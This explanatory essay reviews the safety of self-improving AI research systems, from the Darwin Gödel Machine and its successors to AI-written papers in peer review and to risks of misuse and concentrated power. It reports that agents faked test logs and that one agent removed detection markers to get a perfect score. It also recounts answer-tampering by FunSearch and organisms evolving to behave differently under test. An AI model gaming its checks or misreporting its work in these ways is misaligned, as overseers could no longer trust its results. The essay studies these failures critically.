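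5. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The system did worse without an archive, and also when the same unimproved agent made all the changes.

The agents modified the tools and working methods around their language model. For example, they learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to write several solutions and choose the best. The language model itself never changed.

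After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. On the 50 Polyglot tasks the researchers used during the search, the score had risen from 14 to 38 percent, so those tasks made the gain look bigger than it was. The SWE-bench figures also come from a subset and may be inflated in the same way.

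Most of the improvement was probably real, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran the two agents on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that such gains do not by themselves show that a system is safe. Zhang and colleagues similarly warned that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could worsen misalignment with each generation and produce code too complicated for people to understand.

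### The safeguards and their limits

The 2025 paper describes many more safeguards than Lu and colleagues used a year earlier. It has a safety section, an ethics statement and further discussion in an appendix.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Changes to files and programs on the host computer | What an agent does to its own code, or damage through a flaw in the sandbox |
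| Time and resource limits | How long each run lasts and how much computing it uses | Harm that happens quickly, or builds up over many runs |
| Restricted network access | Which outside computers an agent can reach | Misuse of the connections that remain |
| Narrow task | The kind of improvement the search rewards | What a better coding agent could do elsewhere |
| Record of all code changes | How easily a change can go untraced, since people can inspect and undo it | Changes that nobody reads or understands |
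| Human monitoring | How long a visible problem continues | A bad change before it first runs |

The network restriction could not easily have been total, because the agents depended on language models that other companies provided online.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, says that all self-modification and testing took place "under human supervision". But according to the paper, the system evaluated proposed changes "without any human intervention". Both can be true if people watched the experiment and read the records but did not have to approve each change. In that case, a harmful change could have run in the sandbox before anyone saw it.

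This was a reasonable risk at such a small scale. A SWE-bench run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. A few people could read that many changes, but not the changes from a system that produced thousands of agents.

The agents could not edit the archive or the rules for choosing parents, so no agent could rewrite those rules to make itself more likely to reproduce. This was one of the strongest protections, though the paper doesn't list it among its safeguards. Zhang and colleagues kept this part fixed because they had a limited computing budget, and they suggested letting agents change it in future work, so the protection may disappear as computing gets cheaper.

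Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. They were confident that their work "was never unsafe", but added that larger versions could be unsafe. They released the code with a warning that the programs the model writes "may still behave destructively". They promised that the release would include sandboxing by default and exclude components that gave agents special access to a computer. After the release, the safeguards depended on whoever ran the code.

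### A perfect score without a solution

The agents sometimes reported running tests they hadn't run. The language model would write a fake log of a successful test, and because it later read that log as part of its own record, it proceeded as if the test had passed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. They added special markers that recorded when an agent actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use. Each agent tried three tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. On each task, an agent could score at most 1 for avoiding false reports, and could score higher only if it also used its tools properly.

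Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried methods such as deleting false reports from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers the check needed to detect false reports, although the researchers had told it not to change them.

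The sandbox, time limit and network restrictions didn't prevent the cheating, because the agent stayed within all of them. The researchers found it in the record of code changes. Sakana AI rightly presents this as a success for that record, but people are likely to look closely at a perfect score. An agent that cheated just enough to score 1.7 might have attracted less attention, and because the system selects high-scoring agents as parents more often, it would have had a good chance of passing the cheat on to its descendants.

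The researchers had also hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when it wasn't hidden. But the check relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, and only an instruction protected those markers.

Removing the option altogether is safer. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller that kept the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and it succeeded without them. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring a similar safeguard for self-improving AI, a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. They had not built it.

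Such a part would need to be truly separate from the code it judges. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. According to Dharna and colleagues, FunSearch sometimes produced programs that altered the stored answer to make it easier to match. FunSearch is not self-modifying, but the same could happen in any system whose programs and checks share a computer's memory.

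A test can mislead even when nobody tampers with it. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The researchers tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying there. They had no language model and no plan to deceive anyone, but selection kept the ones that passed the test. A benchmark for self-improving agents could similarly favor agents that behave well only during the benchmark.

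### What the successors changed

Other researchers soon built on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two examples. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that takes into account an agent's descendants as well as its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

These changes affect safety as well as performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each new agent before adding it to the archive. A system that changes its tools during a job can use them right away, which leaves people less time to review them.

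*Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure it uses to propose changes to itself as well. In the original machine, people wrote this procedure and designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* tries the system on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot.

The results suggest that the extra freedom helped. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the improvement procedure stayed fixed. The share of conference decisions the system predicted correctly rose from zero to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a reviewer that people had designed. The starting score was zero mainly because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so the gain is smaller than it looks. On coding, the system did about as well as the original.

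The procedures it learned also transferred to a new subject. Agents that had practiced improving themselves on tasks involving papers and robots were much better at producing agents that could grade solutions to difficult math problems. The original machine showed little sign of such transfer.

This loosens two of the limits from 2025, the narrow task and the fixed, human-written way of proposing changes. It also makes the record of changes harder to review. With the original record, a reader could focus on what a new tool did. If the improvement procedure itself has changed, the reader also has to work out how that will affect later agents.

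Sakana AI was more cautious in a later project, Kumar and colleagues' Digital Red Queen, whose Core War programs ran only in a simulated computer. But Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* says the project lays a foundation for applying recursive self-improvement to cybersecurity, with agents that discover, exploit and patch weaknesses. To be useful, these agents would have to work on real software, so they would lose the protection of a simulated computer. Tierra's organisms would have lost the same protection under Ray's plan to harvest them.

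Cong Lu, who also worked on the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, now lists his affiliation as Recursive, the company Clune co-founded. Richard Socher, another co-founder, imagined a "Eureka machine" in a talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026), that would eventually invent almost everything humanity has yet to invent. The Darwin Gödel Machine was partly limited by its narrow task. A system built to pursue Socher's goal would not have that limit, so it would have to rely more on its other safeguards.

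*AI Finds A Way*, which Clune and Lu wrote with colleagues at several institutions, argues that people will not be able to inspect by hand everything that more capable models do. It says oversight may require automated defenses that keep adapting to new problems, but it also asks who would oversee those defenses. One of its examples is Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search also found prompts that tricked the automated judge into labeling safe answers as unsafe, so the collection filled with useless prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool.

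Zhang and colleagues attributed the safety of their experiments partly to sandboxing and partly to the limited abilities of the language models available in 2025. In 2026, much more capable agents reached real systems outside their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests.

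## How was peer review protected when AI-written papers were submitted?

In 2024, Lu and colleagues warned that people could use the AI Scientist to submit so many papers to conferences and journals that peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid researchers, would be unable to keep up. They also worried that if reviewers came to rely on the system's automated reviewer, reviews might get worse and acquire new biases. They called for disclosure, saying that papers and reviews that were substantially AI-generated "must be marked as such".

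### Cheap papers and lenient reviews

In one of the 2024 experiments, the cheapest language model wrote 36 papers for about $10. The automated reviewer gave them an average score of 3.13 out of 10, so a good conference would probably have rejected nearly all of them. But an expert still has to spend time reading a bad paper to find out that it is bad. The work of writing papers used to limit the number of submissions, and the AI Scientist removed most of that work.

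*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment of the first version, also warned of mass submissions. It noted that some conferences had accepted nonsense papers generated by SciGen, an older program, and that modern AI-written papers are much harder to tell from human ones.

Automated reviewers are one possible response to automated papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of their work published in *Nature*, reported that an improved automated reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers but tended to make the opposite kind of mistake. On 2025 papers, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, it accepted 52 percent of those that the conference had rejected and turned down 17 percent of those that the conference had accepted. Human reviewers were estimated to accept 17 percent of rejected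 papers and turn down 52 percent of accepted ones, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference.

This difference matters a great deal when many weak papers are submitted. At those rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 520 of 1,000 additional weak papers, compared with 170 for human reviewers.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* found that reviews by the system's first version often made superficial criticisms and missed deeper flaws in method. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that AI reviews lack variety and that authors can trick the tools into giving higher scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of AI scientist systems, cites a report that scientists had hidden messages in their papers to game AI reviewers.

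### The 2025 experiment, step by step

The second version of the AI Scientist no longer needed a program written by a person as its starting point. To test it, the team sent its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomed studies of ideas that had failed. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describe the procedure:

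1. **Permission.** The team obtained the agreement of the workshop's organizers and of ICLR's leadership.
2. **Ethics approval.** The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study, as it would other research on human participants. The participants here were the reviewers.
3. **Notice.** Reviewers learned in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They could decline to review such papers.
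4. **A small number of papers.** The team submitted three of the workshop's 43 papers. It chose that number with the organizers to avoid overburdening reviewers.
5. **Review.** One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short.
6. **Withdrawal.** The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw its papers after the review, even if reviewers accepted them, and it did so. The papers did not appear on the conference's public review site.

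The accounts agree on all the main steps, but it is less clear when reviewers were told. Yamada and colleagues also wrote that reviewers learned of the experiment "only after peer review", which seems to contradict the advance notice. Both statements can be true if reviewers knew they might receive AI-generated papers and heard the details later.

Lu and colleagues confirmed in *Nature* that they had decided in advance to withdraw all the AI-generated submissions regardless of the outcome. They said they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it.

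### How much did one success mean?

The workshop never formally accepted the paper. The organizers knew that the team would withdraw it, so they skipped the final step of weighing the reviews and making a decision. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organizers could in theory have rejected it. The *Nature* paper adds that the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, and that the team had tried no other venue. That last point matters because a team that tried twenty workshops and reported only its one success would have shown much less.

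The workshop was also easier to get into than the main ICLR conference, accepting 70 percent of submissions compared with 32 percent. If three typical submissions each had an independent 70 percent chance, at least one would be accepted about 97 percent of the time. The AI Scientist's one acceptance in three was therefore a bit worse than typical authors could expect, and Lu and colleagues conceded that the system could not consistently meet even a workshop's standards.

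The three papers were also the best of a larger number. Sakana AI wrote that people "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues describe more human involvement. The system first produced about 20 ideas. The team then changed its instructions to encourage practical applications and got about 20 more. People chose three of these ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results or text.

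Yamada and colleagues compared their selection of papers to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argued that the same papers would have existed without the selection, and that they could have avoided it by sending everything to the reviewers, which they did not want to do. They are right that the selection doesn't change who wrote the successful paper. But because of it, one success in three doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper, which they said they had not tried to measure.

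The successful paper had serious flaws. It tested a method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't work. The team checked the code and found that about 57 percent of the test examples might also have been in the training data, which would make the test much less reliable. The paper also credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong authors and misinterpreted one of its graphs.

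The two reviews that Yamada and colleagues published mention none of these problems. The team also warned that the unclear description might mislead readers about which part of the network the method acted on. One reviewer made this mistake, yet gave the paper a 7 and reported fairly high confidence. The reviewers may have done a normal job for a workshop, where people present preliminary work, but the episode suggests that passing this kind of review is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is correct. The team helped readers see what the reviewers had missed by publishing its own criticisms with the papers.

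Later publicity sometimes omitted the caveats. When Sakana AI announced the *Nature* paper, it wrote that its system had produced the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process".

### Whom the safeguards protected

The team was much more careful with this experiment than Lu and colleagues had been when they ran the first version's code. Each safeguard had a clear purpose, but most could protect only the people involved in this study.

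| Safeguard | Whom or what it protected | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' permission | The conference, which could refuse or set conditions | Stop people who don't ask |
| Ethics approval | The reviewers, as participants in a study | Protect reviewers at other venues |
| Notice and the right to decline | Reviewers who objected to AI-written papers | Reduce the work for those who stayed |
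| Only three papers, picked by people | Reviewers' time | Limit what other teams submit |
| Advance withdrawal | The scientific record, and other authors' places at the workshop | Give back the time reviewers had spent |

The right to decline was hard to provide because reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. The organizers would have had to keep all three away from anyone who declined.

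If each of the three papers received three reviews, as the successful one did, the workshop's reviewers wrote nine reviews for the experiment. That is a reasonable amount of work for learning how AI-written papers fare. But if 14 more teams had each sent three papers, the number of submissions would have nearly doubled. When teams ask permission first, the organizers can turn some away before reviewers have too many papers.

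The experiment also departed from the team's own rule, stated by Lu and colleagues in 2024, that AI-generated papers must be marked. A label on each paper would have told reviewers which ones to treat differently, so the team used a general warning instead. Sakana AI acknowledged the difficulty and asked whether reviewers should sometimes judge the science first, to avoid bias against AI. This might be sensible in a controlled study whose papers are then withdrawn, but it would be risky as a general policy because reviewers may need to know that a paper is AI-written to look for errors AI tends to make, such as invented results.

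After Sakana AI released the code for the second version in April 2025, anyone could produce such papers, usually in 15 hours or less, without asking a workshop, consulting an ethics board or withdrawing anything. The team's decision to discard most of what the system wrote was probably the most important protection for reviewers' time, but someone who wanted a long list of publications would have little reason to do the same.

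### Companies that did not ask

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, announced that spring that their AI-generated papers had passed review at ICLR workshops. An ICLR spokesperson told TechCrunch in March 2025 that Sakana AI had informed the conference's leaders beforehand, but Intology and Autoscience had not. Some academics complained that the companies were using reviewers as free product testers. Reviewers volunteer to help other researchers and maintain standards in their field, and many would not volunteer to evaluate a company's software.

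Sakana AI also criticized a rival group for its submissions to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, but for different reasons. It pointed out that people had written part of those papers and polished the language, that the track had lower standards than most workshops, and that the reviewers had on average recommended rejection. These criticisms concern who deserved credit for being first, not whether the reviewers had agreed to take part, which was the more important ethical difference.

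Consent was only partial in Sakana AI's experiment. Reviewers could decline, but nobody asked each of them to agree, and the people who submitted the other 40 papers had no say in sharing the reviewers' attention with an AI. The procedure did ensure that the people responsible for the workshop knew about the experiment and could limit it.

### A venue for AI authors

Another solution is to give AI-written papers their own venue. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organized in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. AI reviewers assessed the submissions first, and human experts then judged the most promising ones. Authors had to explain what the AI and the people each contributed, and the organizers published the papers and reviews.

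A separate venue for AI-written papers solves the problem of consent, because everyone involved knows what they are reading. It also uses less human time and produces public evidence about what the systems can do. However, acceptance there carries less prestige than acceptance at ICLR or NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. A researcher who wants a better résumé, or a company that wants to claim its AI can compete with human scientists, will still prefer the ordinary conferences. The separate venue is therefore most useful for people who were already willing to be open about their use of AI.

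### What conferences and arXiv require in 2026

The main venues mostly don't ban AI use, but require people to disclose it and take responsibility for their work. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. It warned that it could reject papers without review if they broke these rules.

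NeurIPS makes authors complete a checklist, which they often include in the paper. In the 2025 version, reproduced in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), authors must state whether the paper describes any use of language models that is "an important, original, or non-standard component of the core methods". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes the same item, answers yes and refers to the relevant section.

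This question would cover an AI that designed and ran the experiments. It may not cover an AI that only wrote the text, since writing isn't normally part of a study's methods. The checklist also asks whether researchers who studied human participants told those participants about the risks and obtained any required ethics approval. A company that secretly tests its AI on reviewers would struggle to give a satisfactory answer.

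arXiv, the website where researchers in computer science and several other fields post papers before or without peer review, asks authors to report significant use of AI writing tools. It doesn't allow them to list an AI as an author, and it holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. In October 2025, its computer science section also stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It explained that language models had made such papers quick and easy to write.

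That rule protects arXiv's moderators partly by passing the work to peer reviewers, who were already overloaded. It also doesn't apply to papers that report new experiments, the kind the AI Scientist writes.

All these rules depend heavily on honesty, because someone who submits dozens of papers to pad a résumé can leave out what the AI did. Venues can punish people they catch, for example when a paper cites articles that don't exist. But AI will make fewer such mistakes as it gets better at writing papers.

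### Has the flood arrived?

Submissions to ICLR rose from about 11,600 for 2025 to more than 19,000 for 2026. AI probably made many of these papers easier to write, but the field was also attracting more researchers and money, so the increase alone does not show how much AI contributed.

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21 percent of the reviews of the 2026 submissions as fully AI-generated, compared with about 1 percent of the papers. It classified about 9 percent of the papers as containing more than half AI-generated text. Detection software makes mistakes, and AI-written text can report an experiment that people designed and ran. But the large gap between reviews and papers suggests that the second harm Lu and colleagues predicted, the spread of automated reviews, had arrived faster than the first. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*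 notes that ICLR had already built AI-generated suggestions into its review process.

Evidence from medicine shows how quickly formulaic papers can multiply. An article on AIhub describes studies that use large public health datasets to link one factor to one outcome, such as eating eggs to dementia. With so many possible combinations, some links will appear by chance. Researchers published an average of four such studies a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in the first ten months of 2024. Peer review failed to stop these papers, since all of them were published. The AI Scientist can't account for them, because it appeared only in August 2024, and some of the increase may have come from academics who wanted more publications.

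Some of the alarming submission numbers are unreliable. Bruno (2026), a professor of radiology who argues that peer review is already broken, writes that in most fields the average journal receives 30 to 100 manuscripts a day. Even 30 a day is about 11,000 a year, so 10,000 such journals would receive more than 100 million manuscripts a year. The average journal can't receive that many, although a few famous ones may.

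His more basic complaint, that there are too few reviewers for the number of manuscripts, is much more plausible. Science News reports that for decades scientists have had more new papers than they could review. AI-written papers therefore enter a system with little spare capacity, where even a modest increase in submissions can do damage. The shortage also makes it tempting for reviewers to let an AI write their reviews, which leaves conferences with less human judgment to catch papers like the one that passed in 2025.

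## Did they consider misuse, weapons and concentration of power?

Flooding a conference with machine-written papers is a mild misuse of an automated scientist. Someone could also use one to make a poison, or a government or armed group could use one in a weapons program. The system's owners might even become too powerful for anyone to stop. An AI that reliably does what its user wants would cause fewer accidents, but it would also be more useful to a poisoner or a dictator.

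The safety section of Clune's 2019 essay mentions neither weapons nor concentrated power. Its closest remark is that some organizations might choose brutal competition because it seemed faster, which concerns how people might build a dangerous AI rather than what they might do with a powerful one.

### A user who means harm

In 2024, Lu and colleagues acknowledged that someone could deliberately use the AI Scientist for unethical research, but their detailed examples were mostly about accidents. If someone asked the system to find interesting new biological materials and connected it to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out experiments, it might create a dangerous virus or poison "without its overseer's intent" and hurt people before anyone stepped in. If someone asked it for interesting new software, it might write dangerous malware.

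Lu and colleagues answered that researchers should urgently learn to align such systems, so that they explore safely and in keeping with "our values". This would help with accidents, but it would not stop a user who wanted the poison unless the system refused some requests or somebody controlled who could use it. The paper proposed neither refusals nor access controls.

They also praised the low cost of the system's papers as a way to democratize research, and planned to build self-improving AI from open models, which anyone can download and run. These choices would help malicious users as well as poorly funded scientists. A company can cut off a customer who keeps asking its hosted model about nerve agents, but it can't take back a model the customer has downloaded.

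In 2026, Lu and colleagues listed "unethical or dangerous experiments" among their concerns, along with overwhelmed reviewers and lost jobs. They also suggested extending the approach to automated chemistry labs.

Other writers on automated labs had already discussed malicious users more directly. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023) warned that self-driving labs, where AI chooses experiments and machines perform them, might help people with malicious intent develop hazardous biological, chemical or nuclear materials. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), which describes Google's AI research assistant, called for technical safeguards against malicious users and the extraction of dangerous knowledge.

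*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says such weapons have been hard to produce because a would-be poisoner needed years of training, ingredients that authorities monitor, and the unwritten know-how to fix a failing experiment. An AI scientist connected to an automated lab might let untrusted people get around these obstacles. The paper distinguishes between acquiring dangerous information and gaining a dangerous capability. A chatbot that explains a recipe provides only the information, while a lab that follows the recipe might also provide the skill.

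One safeguard is to check each experiment before it runs. A lab can compare a requested genetic sequence with those of known pathogens, but this would miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them. *Agentic Economies* therefore recommends also predicting the structure and function of what the experiment would make. This matters especially for open-ended search, which favors unfamiliar results and so may produce dangers that a comparison with known ones would miss.

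It is still unclear how much AI helps people make such weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold people back. The evidence that AI helps with cyberattacks is stronger. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use AI in their operations.

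### Can better steering make misuse worse?

Hughes and colleagues gave misuse one sentence in 2024. They wrote that "without direction", the creations of open-ended AI could pose dual-use dangers, and that the danger grows when the system can act immediately. They cited a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and his colleagues turned a program for designing medicines into one for designing toxic molecules, mainly by making it reward toxicity instead of penalizing it.

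The program in that experiment was dangerous because people had directed it toward poison, not because it lacked direction. Hughes and colleagues wanted to make open-ended systems easier to steer, which would help well-meaning users avoid dangerous results but would also help malicious users find them. Better steering therefore has to come with some limit on who can steer these systems or what they can steer them toward.

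*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) made the question of access more pressing, because anyone with paid online access to a language model could run its search method without expensive hardware. In this method, a language model writes the code for new AI agents, tests them, and uses the results to invent others. After 30 rounds, the best agent for math problems in several languages scored 53.4 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for the best hand-designed agent running on the same model. The designs also worked with other language models.

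Hu and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the code in their experiments would do anything overtly malicious. They still ran it in isolated containers, inspected it by hand and put warnings in their published code. These measures protect researchers from a badly behaved agent, but they do little to protect others from a dishonest researcher, because he or she can delete the warnings.

Hu and colleagues argued that publishing was still beneficial overall, partly because it told people how easy such systems are to build. This is a fair point if others would soon have found the method anyway, since publishing gives defenders time to prepare. But attackers can also learn from the paper how to build such a system, and Hu and colleagues did not compare what each side would gain. They also expected automatically designed agents to be easier to audit, because their steps could be explicit.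 *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), however, warns that automated design can produce complex systems that are hard to audit or control before deployment.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper was more explicit about dual use. Its ethics statement acknowledged that better coding agents could help people create harmful code, but judged that the benefits of the research outweighed the risks. It discouraged people from running the system without a sandbox or using it for security-sensitive work. This is good advice, but careful users are the most likely to follow it.

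### When the user is a state

A state is harder to stop than a lone poisoner because it may have its own laboratories, computing power and experts, and it can pressure companies to cooperate. Refusing service to suspicious customers would do little against a government that owned the AI system.

The advocates wrote very little about misuse, weapons or concentration of power. Ecoffet and colleagues mentioned better weapons only to illustrate the downside of unrestricted creativity, and did not discuss a military that sets out to build them. Hughes and colleagues listed nation states among the groups that AI would affect, but did not consider that a state might want a dangerous invention.

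Other researchers had already treated this as a subject of its own. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) reported growing interest in military uses of generative AI, such as planning. It cautioned that military use is not always weaponization. It also noted that covert projects and secrecy agreements make surveillance and weapons systems hard to evaluate, and suggested that academic conferences adopt codes of ethics on weaponization. Such a code would at least make researchers think about weapons before they publish, though it would not stop an army from developing them.

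A developer might also arm a state unintentionally if its work is stolen. *Agentic Economies* warns that automated research facilities could become targets for state or corporate espionage, and the *International AI Safety Report* says state-associated attackers are already using general-purpose AI. Sakana AI plans to build agents that find, exploit and patch software weaknesses, and a thief could use the exploits without applying the patches.

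### The longer list that Clune signed

Clune and 24 co-authors gave a much fuller account of these dangers in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues warned that AI could enable large-scale crime and terrorism. They wrote that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could entrench global inequality or make automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. They also expected advanced AI to worsen social injustice and weaken people's shared understanding of reality.

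They were especially worried about AI that pursues goals by itself. Malicious people could deliberately give it harmful goals, and well-meaning developers could do so by mistake. Such an AI might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security flaws it had planted in software. Even without plotting, it might gain power because competing companies and armies might hand it important decisions to save time and money. In the worst case, humans could go extinct.

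Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would pay for work on making AI honest, reliable and understandable, and on testing it for dangerous abilities. It would also fund defenses against misuse, including tools to detect biological threats and cyberattacks.

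Their demands on governments were unusually specific. They wanted governments to:

- create well-funded expert institutions that can act quickly;
- protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, register the most powerful AI systems and monitor the use of supercomputers;
- give outside auditors on-site access to the inner workings of these systems from the start of development;
- require developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks acceptably low;
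- hold developers and owners liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented;
- prepare to license exceptionally capable systems, halt their development, or demand security that can withstand state hackers.

Some rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability, so lawmakers would not have to predict when that would happen. Until the rules were ready, companies would commit to specific safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular dangerous abilities.

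This is far more concrete than anything in the 2019 essay, but it has gaps. Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and wanted to spare small, predictable models. The search that Hu and colleagues described trains no model, so regulators might examine the underlying language model and never see the agents people build with it.

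The plan also relies on governments to restrain companies. Bengio and colleagues criticized existing rules for leaving out military systems, but they did not explain how to stop a government from using AI to entrench its own power.

### Why did the field's own papers cover less?

Clune signed the *Science* paper along with specialists in law and governance, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He accepted its list of risks, but he might not have written the same list by himself.

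Timing explains some of the difference from the 2019 essay, since AI had become much more capable by 2023. It doesn't explain the short passages in the August 2024 papers on the AI Scientist and automated agent design. Hu and colleagues cited the *Science* paper when they mentioned the wider debate about advancing AI, but called the debate "beyond this paper's scope". Technical papers do need limits, but the people who invent a method are often best placed to see how someone could abuse it, and a general paper about AI won't cover those specific abuses.

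Clune had a similar reason in 2019, when he confined himself to ethical issues "unique" to AI-GAs, since any powerful AI might help a terrorist or a tyrant. But he also discussed how hard AI-GAs would be to understand, a problem he admitted hand-built systems share, so he could have asked whether AI-GAs would make power easier to concentrate. They might, because he thought building AI by hand could require a huge team working for years, while an AI-GA would replace much of that work with computation. A smaller team would include fewer people who might object, resign or warn the public.

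A deeper reason is probably that the field usually imagines a well-meaning experimenter. Ecoffet and colleagues, for example, worried about searches and agents that fail to do what the experimenter really wants. But if the experimenter wants to hurt people, such failures might protect them.

### How could self-improving research concentrate power?

Bengio and colleagues supplied two of the main premises. AI already helps people make AI faster, and a developer can copy a finished system millions of times. They did not develop these into an account of how one company might come to dominate, but the argument could go like this:

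1. A company's AI becomes good enough to speed up the company's own research.
2. The company uses it to build a better AI, which speeds up the research further. Rivals without such an AI continue at the old pace.
3. The company runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can also do other work, such as hacking, designing weapons or persuading voters.
4. The owners now need less cooperation from other people. Engineers, soldiers and officials can refuse orders or leak plans, but an AI that always obeys its owners would do neither.

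In an example with invented numbers, company A is six months ahead of company B, and both are advancing at the normal rate. A's AI then makes its research three times as fast. After six months, B reaches the point where A got this boost, and gets the same one. By then, A is ahead by a year and a half of normal progress. B is still six months behind on the calendar, but A made three times the normal progress in each of those months. If later advances brought further boosts, the gap would keep growing.

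Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on what the extra progress produces, which might be only slightly better chatbots or a way to disable a rival's computers. A shortage of chips or data could slow the leader, and rivals could hire its staff or steal its methods. Governments could step in only if they knew what was happening, and some of the clearest signs of Anthropic's acceleration were hidden from outsiders. Bengio and colleagues criticized existing rules for leaving out systems still in research and development, where most of this process would take place.

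Clune wrote in 2019 that AI-GAs would need "extraordinary amounts of computation", and considered it an advantage that they could easily use more as it became available, but he did not discuss who would own the computers. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review of the ethics literature, found that critics already blamed the high cost of large models for centralizing power in a few laboratories. Hu and colleagues showed that designing agents has become cheap, but designers who rent a model depend on the company that owns it.

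Measures against misuse can worsen the concentration of power. If only one company may run a dangerous system, fewer criminals can use it, but the company gains more control over everyone else. Publishing the system has the opposite effects. Clune preferred to make the risks of AI-GAs public rather than leave them as "the secret knowledge of a few experts". That is a good argument for discussing the risks openly, but it doesn't settle whether developers should publish the systems themselves.

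Outside auditors offer a partial way around this dilemma, because they can inspect a system without it being released. They would need to be independent enough to report what they found, and someone would need the authority to act on it.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explained why he had co-founded Recursive and cited the *Science* paper as evidence that he took the dangers seriously. But the essay does not discuss weapons, malicious users or who should control the technology. Its closest remark is that "we need to completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit.

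Sharing the benefits of AI is important because superintelligence could make a few people enormously rich while putting many others out of work. But a company could share the benefits without sharing power. It could give everyone free medicine and education and still decide by itself which governments received its most dangerous tools. If nobody could overrule the company, it could also stop providing the medicine and education.

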